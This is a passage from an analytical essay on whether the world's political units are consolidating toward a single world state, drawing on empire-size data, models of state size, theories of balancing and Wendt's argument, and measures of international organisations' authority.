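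In 1975 the effective number of political units was 21 by area, 14 by population and 10 by gross national product, so economic power was more concentrated than land or people. But nobody can measure economic power reliably for ancient empires, so there is no long trend to extend.

### Has the trend by area ended too?

The area-based number rose from 9 in 1925 to 19 in 1990, mostly through decolonisation, and then to 24 when the Soviet Union broke up. This rise doesn't refute the long trend, because the world was still slightly more concentrated than Taagepera's curve implies for 1995, when it gives about 29. The British Empire had taken the number far below the curve, and the end of the empire brought the number back toward the curve.

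A better reason to doubt that the trend will continue is that states have now divided up all the land except Antarctica. Many record-breaking empires grew by claiming places where few people lived. Sargon of Akkad took in desert between Mesopotamia and Syria, the Mongols held vast areas of steppe, and Britain had the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. A new record would require one state to take land from others or merge with them. Expansion into sparsely populated land may also explain why the jump around 1600 appears in the area data but not in the population data, since it makes an empire much larger without adding many subjects.

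Conquest has also become rarer. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the 2024 book, noted that it lacked any discussion of the norm of territorial integrity that states adopted after 1945. He pointed out that large states have barely expanded since then, apart from a few mergers, and he thought further break-ups were more likely than large territorial gains. Taagepera's tables include one sizeable exception, China's conquest of Tibet in 1950, listed at 1.2 million square kilometres. One exception in half a century does little to weaken Gleditsch's point, but the norm is less than a century old and could still fail.

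In *Beyond States and Empires*, Chabal, Feinman and Skalník (2004) called the old expectation of a direct path to world government "a flight of fancy". But a return to the fragmentation of earlier centuries is also unlikely. Taagepera calculated that if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet regained independence, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India, the effective number of polities would still be below 30. For the world to become as fragmented as it was in 1500, the United States, Brazil, Australia and the core areas of Russia, China and Canada would have to break into several pieces each. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history exist now. The data since 1800 fit a stable level of a few dozen effective polities about as well as a slow decline toward one.

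Some scholars think integration has continued in a form that maps do not show. *Global State Formation* counts international organisations and a growing global civil society as part of the trend toward larger polities. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, found only a modest increase in the average population of nations during the twentieth century, and suggested that voluntary federation through the League of Nations and the United Nations might have replaced conquest. He reported that federation and population density were closely related, with an R² of 0.75. However, he had only eleven data points, one per decade, and two quantities that both change steadily over a century will usually correlate whether or not one causes the other. A state also loses far less independence by joining the United Nations than by being conquered.

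### How far can the numbers be trusted?

The ancient figures contain errors. In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires*, the historian Sean Manning notes that a later list drawing on Taagepera's work includes a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres in 585 BC. Most specialists had concluded by the 1990s that no such empire existed. Archaeologists have found none of the monumental buildings, standard storehouses or royal seals that an Iranian empire between the Assyrians and the Persians would probably have left. Manning also calculated the size of Achaemenid Persia by adding up the areas of the modern countries it once ruled. He got 6.9 million square kilometres, while Taagepera, relying on a 1968 atlas, had 5.5 million.

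Errors of this size matter more for individual empires than for the trend. If Persia was a quarter larger than Taagepera thought, the effective number around 500 BC would fall by a little over a third at most, which is small compared with a decline from somewhere near a million to 24. Without the Medes, the jump around 600 BC would come a few decades later, with the Persians.

Treating the whole Earth as one system is harder to defend, because people in the Americas had no contact with Eurasia for most of the record. Taagepera argued that the curve's good fit supported this assumption, since the curve would fit poorly if the assumption were badly wrong. But if two isolated hemispheres had each consolidated on their own, the combined number of political units would have fallen in much the same way, so the fit can't show that one process was at work everywhere.

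Atlases also record territory, which is only part of what a singleton would control. Mapmakers would probably give a world federation a single colour, as they do the United States. But if a superintelligent machine ruled over two hundred states and left them in place, mapmakers might change nothing, and the effective number would stay at about 24. The dates in the table are therefore forecasts only of a world state, not of other kinds of singleton.

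## Why did political units grow, and would the same causes carry them to one?

States grew largely because size helped them in war, rulers learned to govern from a distance, and larger populations could share the cost of a government. These causes explain the growth from villages to empires fairly well, but they are weaker reasons to expect the final step from a few powers to one. The competition between states that made size useful would end once only one state was left. Fast communication makes a world state possible but doesn't give people a reason to want one, and they may prefer a separate government closer to home even if it costs them more.

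### War and the trapped losers

In 1970 Carneiro argued that the first states formed where the losers of a war had nowhere to go, a condition he called circumscription. In his account, a defeated village in the Amazon forest could move away and clear new land, so war kept people scattered. In coastal Peru, desert, sea and mountains enclosed each valley. Once farmers had filled the good land, villages fought over it, and the losers had to stay and pay tribute. The officials who collected the tribute and put down revolts were the beginnings of a government. Villages combined into chiefdoms and chiefdoms into kingdoms, until a single empire ruled many valleys. Carneiro added that crowded neighbours could also keep a defeated village from moving away.

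The whole Earth is now circumscribed in this sense, because almost no habitable land remains outside existing states. But while a Peruvian chief who won a war gained tribute, a country that won a nuclear war might be devastated itself and gain only ruins.

*Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* makes circumscription part of a loop. Growing populations migrate until they run out of land. The crowded groups then fight, and hierarchies form within and between them. These hierarchies often promote new technology, which feeds more people, and the population grows again. Like any cause based on crowding, the loop would weaken if the world's population stopped growing.

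*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested a related theory with a computer simulation. The simulation divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres on a side, and each farming square began as an independent polity. Polities attacked their neighbours, and the winner took the loser's square. Rugged land helped defenders. Chariots, cavalry and other military technologies spread outward from the steppe and made war more intense.

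Societies in the simulation could also acquire institutions that kept a large group from splitting up. These institutions were a burden to maintain, so societies tended to lose them in peaceful regions. Where war was intense, groups with them defeated groups without them, and the losers sometimes adopted the winners' institutions. Large states therefore appeared first near the steppe and then spread.

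Turchin and his colleagues compared their model's results with maps of real states between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where and when large states appeared. With the spread of military technology removed, it accounted for only 16 percent. This is good evidence that war helped create large states, but the test was about where they arose, so it doesn't show whether their number tends toward one.

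Later work also found that war mattered, though not alone. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 possible causes using Seshat, a database of past societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially the iron weapons and cavalry of the first millennium BC. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) simulated states that could collapse as well as expand. The simulation matched history only when it included specific advances in armies and farming in particular regions and at particular times. On this account, growth depended on a few lucky inventions as well as on constant pressure.

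Selection through war also weakens as the number of competitors falls. When hundreds of states compete, badly run ones tend to lose and good institutions tend to spread, but when only three remain, a single defeat may owe more to luck than to institutions. A world state would have no better-run neighbour to conquer it if it let its courts and tax offices decay.

Some pressure toward stronger institutions would remain even if a state had no rivals. *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies* (Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues, 2026) argues that denser populations need formal rules because people deal with more people than they can know personally. Data on hundreds of past polities fit the paper's prediction that social complexity grows with the one-sixth power of population. The world has nearly six times as many people as India or China, so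 a world state would need only about a third more complexity than either (6 to the power of 1/6 is 1.35). This extrapolates beyond any polity in the data, but it suggests that population size may not be the main obstacle.

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that war made the state and the state made war. Some theorists have gone further and doubted that a state could exist without foreign relations. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* rejects this, because class conflict, fiscal crises and new technology have also shaped states, and because the wish to end war could be a reason to build a world state. It compares the task to the creation of the first states, which people in at least six regions built without a state to copy. The comparison makes a world state easier to imagine, but a world state would lack the rivals that helped hold the first states together after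 they formed.

### Messages and governors

The Persian Royal Road ran for about 2,500 kilometres from Sardis, near the Aegean Sea, to Susa. The Greek historian Herodotus counted 111 stations along it and put the journey at about ninety days on foot. Royal couriers relayed messages between stations on fresh horses, and a message could probably cover the distance in little more than a week. News of a revolt could therefore reach the king before the revolt had spread far.

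The Persian king also divided his empire among governors, called satraps, who collected taxes and kept order in his name. To govern distant provinces, a ruler has to receive news quickly or trust someone there to act, and the Persians did both. Taagepera attributed the jump in the size of empires around 600 BC to better delegation.

The telegraph sped up communication far more. News of the Indian rebellion of 1857 took about six weeks to reach London. After new lines and cables connected Britain and India in 1870, a message could arrive within hours.

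Faster messages help a ruler whether or not there are foreign enemies, so this cause would still operate in a world with one state. But it only removes a limit on size. By 1900 London could telegraph most of the places it governed, yet within seventy years nearly all of them were independent. Nationalist newspapers and organisers used the telegraph too. A signal can now cross the planet in a fraction of a second, and making it faster would hardly help anybody govern. Slow messages were probably not the main obstacle to a world state, because the telegraph removed that obstacle more than a century ago and no world state has formed.

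The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government expands, so a world monarchy would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, argues that better technology doesn't solve this problem, since people can communicate without forming a community, and that it may even make despotism more likely. Much of his speech defends patriotism rather than analysing evidence, but the end of the British Empire supports his point about communication, because its subjects did not want London to rule them even though they could hear from it faster than ever.

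Delegation is also risky, because a governor with his own taxes and troops can become a rival. Several Persian satraps, for example, revolted in the 360s BC. Foreign enemies give a governor a reason to stay under the centre's protection, but they also give him possible allies if he rebels. A world state would have no foreign enemies, so its governors would lack both that reason for loyalty and those allies, and it is hard to say which matters more.

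### One government or two?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treated the size of countries as a trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A larger country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but more of its people live far from the capital and dislike its policies. The trade-off doesn't depend on an outside enemy, so it can apply to a world with one state.

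In one model, the world's people live evenly along a line of length 1. Every state needs one government, which costs *k* however many people it serves. A person right next to the government gets a benefit *g* from it. Each unit of distance removes a fraction *a* of that benefit, so a person at distance *d* loses *gad*. Distance also stands for disagreement, because people who live far apart want different policies.

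Now divide the line into *N* equal states, each with its government in the middle. A state has length 1/*N*, so nobody is more than 1/(2*N*) from the government, and the average distance is half that, 1/(4*N*). With the total population set at 1, the total cost is:

*C* = *kN* + *ga*/(4*N*)

The first term is what the governments cost, and it rises with every extra state. The second is the loss from distance, which falls. To find the lowest total, set the rate of change to zero:

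*k* − *ga*/(4*N*²) = 0

Solving for *N* gives the efficient number of states:

*N*\* = √(*ga*/4*k*)

The number of states has to be a whole number, so for the last step it is more useful to compare one state with two directly. One state costs *k* + *ga*/4 and two cost 2*k* + *ga*/8, so one costs less if *ga* < 8*k*. In the table below, *k* is 1.

| Cost of distance (*ga*) | Total with one state | Total with two | Total with three | Cheapest |
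|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 3.50 | One |
| 16 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.33 | Two |
| 36 | 10.00 | 6.50 | 6.00 | Three |

Merging states therefore keeps saving on government until only one state is left, but the savings may not be large enough to justify going that far. A fall in the cost of distance favours fewer states, while a fall in the cost of government favours more, because a second government becomes easier to afford. If AI lowered both *k* and *a*, its effect on the number of states would depend on which fell more.

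Even if a single world state were efficient, some people could still be better off leaving it. A person at either end of the line is half its length from a world government and bears a total burden of *k* + *ga*/2, where *k* is their share of the taxes. With two states, the nearest government would be only a quarter of the line away, but half as many people would pay for it, so that person's burden would be 2*k* + *ga*/4. People at the ends therefore prefer two states whenever *ga* is above 4*k*, although a world state remains efficient until *ga* reaches 8*k*.

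The centre could offer them lower taxes to stay, provided its own citizens agreed to pay more. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that democratic votes would generally produce more countries than is efficient.

Without foreign trade, a country's market ends at its borders, so a small country has few customers and cannot specialise much. Open trade removes one of the main disadvantages of being small, because firms can sell to the whole world. Singapore and Luxembourg, for example, are rich although their home markets are tiny. The 1997 model therefore predicts more countries as the world economy integrates.

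Suppose, as a simple extension of the model, that dividing the world market in two costs an extra *b*. One state is then better than two if *ga* is below 8(*k* + *b*). If *ga* is 12 and *k* and *b* are both 1, the threshold is 16, so one state is better. Open trade reduces *b* to zero, which lowers the threshold to 8 and makes two states better.

Defence can be added in the same way. If each of two states spends *d* on protection from the other, one state is cheaper whenever *ga* is below 8(*k* + 2*d*). The last merger would save all of this spending, because no rival would remain. Defence is therefore the clearest case of a cause that becomes stronger at the last step. But two states that trust each other can save most of the money without merging. Alesina and Spolaore's later book, *The Size of Nations* (2003), also treats protection as a benefit of size, so a more peaceful world can support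 smaller countries.

### When weaker powers combine

The causes discussed so far explain why a larger state might be stronger or cheaper to run, but they leave out how other states respond. Those states may join forces against any power that seems likely to dominate them, which scholars of international relations call balancing.

By 1812, Napoleon controlled or influenced most of Europe. After his invasion of Russia failed, Prussia and Austria, which he had forced into alliances, joined Russia and Britain and helped defeat him. In the Second World War, the coalition against Nazi Germany included the Soviet Union, the United States and the British Empire, even though communist and capitalist governments deeply distrusted each other.

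Suppose one power holds 40 percent of the world's military strength and two others hold 30 percent each. Together the weaker two have 60 percent and can defeat the strongest. If the strongest conquers one of them and keeps its resources, the balance becomes 70 to 30 and the survivor is in serious danger. Each of the weaker powers therefore has a reason to defend the other. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) made balancing central to the subject, argued that this pattern doesn't depend on good judgment by every government, because states that fail to balance tend to disappear and those that balance remain.

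However, balancing is a coordination problem. All the threatened states gain if the would-be conqueror loses, but each would rather let the others do the fighting. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and fought it only after Germany invaded in 1941. The United States joined the war after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. In ancient China, Qin's rivals formed alliances against it, but Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered the rivals one by one.

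Balancing also failed to prevent past regional "universal empires". *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* notes that East Asia kept this pattern of empire until Europeans absorbed its states into their own system in the nineteenth century. It attributes Europe's resistance to such an empire partly to capitalism. The Dutch and the British grew rich from trade, finance and colonies rather than from tribute paid by conquered neighbours, and Britain and later the United States could organize coalitions against anyone who tried to conquer the continent.

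Another explanation is geographical. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early unity to a core of very productive farmland in the north, while mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best land. The world as a whole looks more like Europe, since oceans separate its main centres of population and industry.

Coalitions protect a world of several great powers better than a world of two. If only two remain, neither can recruit a third, so each has to rely on its own strength and on smaller allies. During the Cold War, the threat of nuclear retaliation gave much of the protection that a coalition would have given. Coalitions may thus stop a conqueror early but offer less protection once only one rival is left. They could also form too slowly to counter a fast-growing lead in AI.

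### Wendt's route to a world state

States balance against a power that threatens their independence. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt described how states might come to give up that independence themselves. He defined a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and might even use their national armies, as long as a common authority could command them. He thought the European Union would qualify if it completed its development and expanded to the whole world.

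Part of the argument is that under anarchy, a state that falls behind in military technology risks defeat, so states keep developing deadlier arms and war becomes steadily more destructive. Wendt called this the logic of anarchy. Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, had already argued that nuclear weapons make it useful to organise security globally, because a single state can no longer protect its people.

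Wendt didn't think fear was enough. Nuclear powers that can deter each other may prefer a stand-off to a common government. Even if every state would be safer under a world authority, each may distrust the others too much to help create it. This is the commitment problem again, since an authority can enforce promises only once it exists.

He therefore added Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. People want others to accept that they have rights and count for something, and they want the same for their nation. Some will risk their lives for it. A master can force a slave to show respect, but respect from someone he considers worthless means little to him, and the slave will resist when he can. Wendt concluded that recognition lasts only when it is mutual. When groups recognise each other as equals, they also begin to see themselves as members of a larger group.

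He expected this process to pass through five stages.

| Stage | Relations between states | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Enemies with no rights | They conquer or exhaust one another |
| Society of states | Rivals that accept one another's sovereignty but fight limited wars | War becomes costlier and citizens object to dying in it |
| World society | Members that settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of an aggressor |
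| Collective security | Allies that defend any member under attack | A member can still leave and rearm |
| World state | Members of one authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt saw no internal reason for it to collapse |

States might skip stages or slip back. A conqueror could unite the world at the start, but Wendt thought such an empire would break up unless it recognised its subjects as equals. In a draft from January 2003, he guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. In the version published that December, he wrote "100–200(?) years" and added that the argument did not depend on the date.

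Great powers are the hardest case for the theory, because they have the most to lose from a world state. Wendt expected weaker states and groups to keep demanding enforceable rights, and to become more dangerous as destructive weapons spread. Small and middle powers could also federate into new great powers. He thought rational great powers would eventually prefer a world state to these growing threats. But they might instead build better defences, keep the weapons from spreading or buy off the most dangerous challengers, as they often do now.

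National identity usually depends partly on a contrast with foreigners, and a world state would have no foreigners. Wendt replied that the state and its citizens could recognise each other, and that the state could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany does with the Nazi period. But Germany also has neighbours to contrast itself with, and memories of a violent past may fade after several peaceful centuries.

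### Could people choose otherwise?

Wendt compared the growth of a world state to the development of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death intervenes. Biologists know how an embryo will develop because they have watched many others, but we have only one planet's states to observe. Wendt acknowledged this problem and suggested testing the theory against the past consolidation of states, the histories of individual states and computer models, though he didn't think any of these could settle the question.

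Wendt also counts opposite outcomes as support for his theory. Mergers of states fit the trend, and so does the nationalist breakup of an empire, because in his view people have to win recognition before they can join a larger union freely. He may be right, but if both outcomes fit the theory, neither does much to test it.

The instability of the first four stages also doesn't show that the world will reach the fifth. The world could move back and forth among those four for a very long time, or humanity could become extinct first. Wendt argues that deadlier weapons push states toward a common authority, but these weapons also make extinction more likely, so they could raise or lower the chance of a world state.

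Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt, who had become famous for claiming that anarchy is what states make of it, had abandoned his own constructivist approach. Constructivists hold that the interests and identities of states come from shared ideas, which people can change. Shannon argued that very little is beyond human control, except perhaps death. If people make their identities, they can keep making national ones.

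Wendt had partly anticipated this in the 2003 article, where he wrote that human choices affect the route to a world state, its timing and the quality of life along the way. He answered Shannon by again separating these choices from the larger process, which limits where they can lead. The two levels are compatible in principle, just as a city can have a predictable rush hour even though thousands of drivers freely decide when to leave for work. But traffic planners can base their predictions on records of many earlier mornings, while Wendt has to rely on his account of what people want and which arrangements will satisfy them.

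Wendt treats the struggle for recognition as a disagreement that ends in a shared identity. A 2025 criticism, drawing on the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott, holds that every project to build such an identity also creates opponents, and that neither side need ever win. For example, in the 2010s, support for proposals to restrain the use of the veto in the United Nations Security Council in cases of mass atrocity grew to more than a hundred governments, including France and Britain. The United States, Russia and China, whose consent mattered most, remained opposed.

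### A forecast from three schools of thought

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) reached a similar forecast without relying on a single theory. They considered the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. They argued that a world system of governance would cause much of that fall by making great-power wars less likely, easing arms races and helping countries cooperate.

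Their term means global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would count, and so would a close union of sovereign states. The forecast could therefore come true without producing a singleton, since the members of such a union might keep the power to leave or to defeat its decisions.

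Jebari and Adler found a route to such a system in each of three schools of international relations. Realists think anarchy makes states put their own security first. Some of them concluded after 1945 that nuclear weapons had made separate states unable to protect themselves. Deudney would spread control of these weapons among several authorities that all have to agree, rather than give it to a single world state. Jebari and Adler used Wendt's theory for the constructivist route. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war between countries becomes almost impossible.

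The three theories are better read as possible ways to reach a system of global governance than as independent confirmations that it will happen. The schools disagree about how the world works, so at least some of their premises must be wrong, and each school includes scholars who expect no such system. Even Deudney, according to Wendt, claimed only that integration was probable.

Jebari and Adler have less evidence for the timing. In the introduction they expect the system to emerge "over the course of one or two centuries", but later they say a few centuries. The only date they had from international relations theory was Wendt's guess. They relied on two trends from the past fifty years, the growth of international institutions and the rise of trade from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022. Fifty years is a short basis for such a forecast. Open trade also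 makes it easier for small countries to survive on their own in Alesina and Spolaore's model, so rising trade can weaken the case for a common government even if it encourages common rules.

Jebari and Adler also answered several objections, including the objection that a world government would reduce extinction risk only slightly. The philosopher David Thorstad had pointed out that the United States already contains about 4 percent of humanity and China about 17 percent, so their governments already have a considerable interest in human survival. By his reasoning, a world government's interest would be only about twenty times as great as the American government's. Jebari and Adler replied that the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry between states. This is a good answer, because two governments that both value survival can still be caught in an arms race.

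They answered the worry that the system might not last by citing Wendt, Deudney and the liberal theorist Francis Fukuyama, who all expected their preferred arrangement to be stable. This shows that the theories are consistent with a lasting system, but it is not evidence that one would last.

The system might also come too late. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk per century stayed constant, the chance would be about 31 percent over two centuries and 84 percent over ten. Jebari and Adler accepted that nobody can say with confidence whether the wait will be centuries or millennia, but thought the trends in trade and institutions made centuries more likely.

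The last objection comes from the realist John Mearsheimer, who argues that no state can dominate the whole world because armies struggle to cross oceans. He calls this the "stopping power of water". Jebari and Adler replied that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of a barrier than it was for the British Empire. They are probably right that the barrier has weakened. But a state that can attack a distant country may still be unable to occupy and govern it, and a nuclear-armed defender could deter an attacker that could easily reach it.

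Mearsheimer also rejects the peaceful route. He argues that international institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot overcome the rivalry between them, so states that want to stay independent will not submit. Jebari and Adler say only that liberal scholars dispute this, although their forecast of a peaceful union depends on his being wrong. His argument can be tested by checking whether international institutions have made powerful states obey decisions they opposed.

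## Have global institutions gained the power to decide and enforce?

International institutions have gained some power to decide matters without every member's consent, mostly on narrow subjects. They have gained much less power to enforce their decisions, and almost none against a great power that objects. Global coordination can grow by adding international bodies, by covering more states and subjects, or by gaining authority over members that disagree. Only growth in authority brings the world closer to a singleton, and it has been the slowest of the three.

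### More bodies with more to do

Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* covers organisations with at least three member states from 1815 to 2014. An organisation must also have a permanent secretariat and hold a full meeting at least once every ten years, according to Hernangómez's *Get started with igoR*, a guide to software for the data. The data include 534 organisations, many of which no longer exist. An earlier version listed 528 founded by 2005, of which 178 had ceased to exist and 350 remained.

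The number of these formal organisations barely grew in the nineteenth century, rose steeply after 1945 and levelled off in the 1990s, according to *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020). Since the 1980s, governments have increasingly set up informal bodies instead, such as the G20, in which leaders or ministers meet repeatedly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 informal bodies, about 32 percent of which deal mainly with security, compared with 4 percent of formal organisations.

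Informal bodies let governments cooperate without binding themselves. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its members decide case by case whether to join an operation, but it has still organised significant seizures. The number of international bodies can therefore rise because states want to cooperate while staying free to refuse.

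The United Nations has also grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, so its rules reach almost everyone. But most of the new members were former colonies or parts of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and each gained its own legal right to refuse. The growth in membership therefore partly reflects the division of the world into more states.

Regional organisations have also taken on more subjects. The Loop's *When international organisations grow, power spreads* reports that power dispersed within these organisations, although the researchers had expected it to concentrate in the most capable parts of each one. An organisation can therefore take on many new tasks without gaining a single centre that directs them. It may still have authority, since federal states also divide power among several branches.

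### How to score authority

Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) define political authority as "the power to make collective decisions based on a recognized obligation to obey". Their Measure of International Authority covers 76 organisations from 1950, and its latest release runs to 2019. It separates delegation, in which states hand tasks to independent officials, parliaments or courts, from pooling, in which governments decide together and may outvote one another.

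*From Scoring to Aggregation*, a chapter of the same book, explains the method. The researchers examined six kinds of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. To measure delegation, they asked how far independent bodies propose each decision, make it and settle disputes about it. For example, if an independent secretariat (scored 1) and the member governments (scored 0) can both propose policy, the score for proposing is 0.5. If only governments can adopt policy, the score for adopting is 0. If a moderately strong court settles disputes, that scores 0.5. The delegation score for policy is the average of the three, or 0.33.

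For pooling, a decision by consensus scores 0.33, one by a special majority 0.66 and one by a simple majority 1. The researchers multiply the score by a weight below 1 if the decision isn't fully binding or if governments still have to ratify it at home.

| Rule for taking a decision | Voting score | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, binding on all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consensus, binding on all | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
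| Two-thirds majority, binding only on states that ratify | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Simple majority, not binding | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

They score the proposal stage and the final decision in this way and average the two. Their scores for the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975 to 2010 rose, mostly after the Cold War.

| Average score | 1975 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
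| Pooling | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The increase in pooling equals an organisation moving from consensus to a special majority on two of the six kinds of decision. Across all 76 organisations since 1950, delegation rose in 44, while pooling rose in 37 and fell in 12.

These are real changes, but an organisation can score 0.33 for pooling even if it can never bind a state against its will, as the middle rows of the first table show. The 2010 average is barely above that. Some organisations score far higher and others far lower, so the average doesn't describe a typical one. Independent bodies seldom have a formal vote in the final decision. Delegation at that stage averaged 0.052 out of 1 over the whole period, and the median was zero.

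If both averages kept rising as fast as they did from 1992 to 2010, they would reach 1 around 2240. Even then the world might have no government, because the index measures each organisation's rules for its own subjects, and members could still leave. The index also scores written rules, whether or not anyone obeys them.

*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) describes a separate dataset covering 34 organisations from 1920 to 2013, with similar results. The organisations' authority has grown over time and is highest in setting agendas and settling disputes. Monitoring and enforcement remain relatively weak, and governments still largely control policy in most of the organisations.

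### Who gives up the veto, and over what?

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the International Civil Aviation Organization have both abolished the national veto in all six kinds of decision. Organisations with a much broader remit rarely do. GIGA's *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017) argues that this is because a government can tolerate defeat on a technical subject, but a majority in an organisation that deals with many subjects could threaten its central interests. General-purpose organisations therefore tend to create independent secretariats and courts while keeping the national veto.

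As the number of states has grown, majority rule has sometimes become more attractive, because consensus is harder to reach in a larger group. The International Maritime Organization had this problem with its shipping rules, which two thirds of its members had to ratify. In 1972 it began to treat members as having agreed unless they objected by a deadline. By creating new states, the break-up of empires thus helped to weaken the veto in some organisations, though a state that objected in time was still not bound by the rule.

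Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, some decisions bind every member country, including those that voted against them. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country may decline to ratify. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty gave them a reason to join, and every UN member eventually did.

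The protocol has eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it originally covered, which is good evidence that states can solve a serious global problem without a singleton. But this problem was easier to solve because relatively few companies made the chemicals, and they could develop affordable substitutes. In practice the parties have made their decisions by consensus, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey a burdensome decision that it had voted against.

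Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote of its board and its general conference, which makes it one of the organisations whose members pool the most decision-making power. In the early 1990s its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea left the agency in 1994, announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but the agency couldn't stop it and could only refer the case to the UN Security Council.

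### From the League to the Security Council

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, usually needed a unanimous vote to act. In October 1931 Japan cast the only vote against a resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, which was enough to defeat it. When the League condemned the occupation in 1933, Japan announced that it would leave the League. The League imposed economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, but they left out oil, and members dropped them after Italy conquered the country.

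The United Nations has more authority on paper. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can make a decision that binds every state, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it. In 1990 the Council demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait and then authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

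Of the UN's 193 members, only the five permanent members of the Security Council have kept the individual veto that members of the League's Council had. This is a significant increase in authority over weaker states, though a permanent member can also protect its friends, as the United States has done for Israel and Russia for Syria. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* treats the United Nations and the international financial institutions as a "proto-state". It points out that countries, unlike provinces of a federation, can go to war with one another and remain UN members.

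### The Baruch Plan and the movement for a world government

The Baruch Plan, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, proposed an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines, and to license and inspect the rest. A state that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

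The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with governments banning and destroying atomic weapons before they worked out controls, and it insisted on keeping the veto. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have made the United States disarm before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

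The failure discouraged a popular movement for world government. Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president in 1940, had published the bestseller *One World* during the war. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, called for an immediate world state to prevent a third world war. As late as 1950, *Reader's Digest* was serialising a book by the campaigner Emery Reves, and a Senate subcommittee was considering motions for world federation.

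In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Campbell Craig thinks the Baruch Plan's failure signalled the end of the world government movement. No state would trust a world government while others had atomic bombs or could soon build them. He adds that the Americans who drafted the plan quietly intended to clear the way for the United States and the Soviet Union to continue their atomic projects. If he is right, at least one government didn't want a deal, so the plan's failure is weaker evidence that two willing governments couldn't have reached one.

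The argument for a world state survived the movement. Around 1960 the American realists Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they did not know how to create one. Bertrand Russell had once thought the way to do it was to go to war with the Soviet Union.

Craig described a revival of interest in world government among scholars after the Cold War. They worried about climate change, terrorism and mass atrocities as well as nuclear war, and thought every government would rather leave these problems to others. Some, such as Anthony McGrew and David Held, wanted to strengthen existing institutions, which Held also wanted to put under democratic control. Wendt and Deudney thought this wouldn't be enough while great powers could still start wars. Craig expected the idea to fade again if a rising power such as China balanced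 the United States and began a new cold war. China has since risen, and relations between the two have deteriorated much as he feared. The revival he described took place mainly in universities, and academic interest is weak evidence of what governments will accept.

### The European Union without an army

Members of the European Union have given up their vetoes on more important subjects than members of any other international organisation. On most matters, 15 of the 27 governments can pass a law over the objections of the rest if they represent 65 percent of the EU's population. The directly elected European Parliament usually has to agree, and national courts apply the law.

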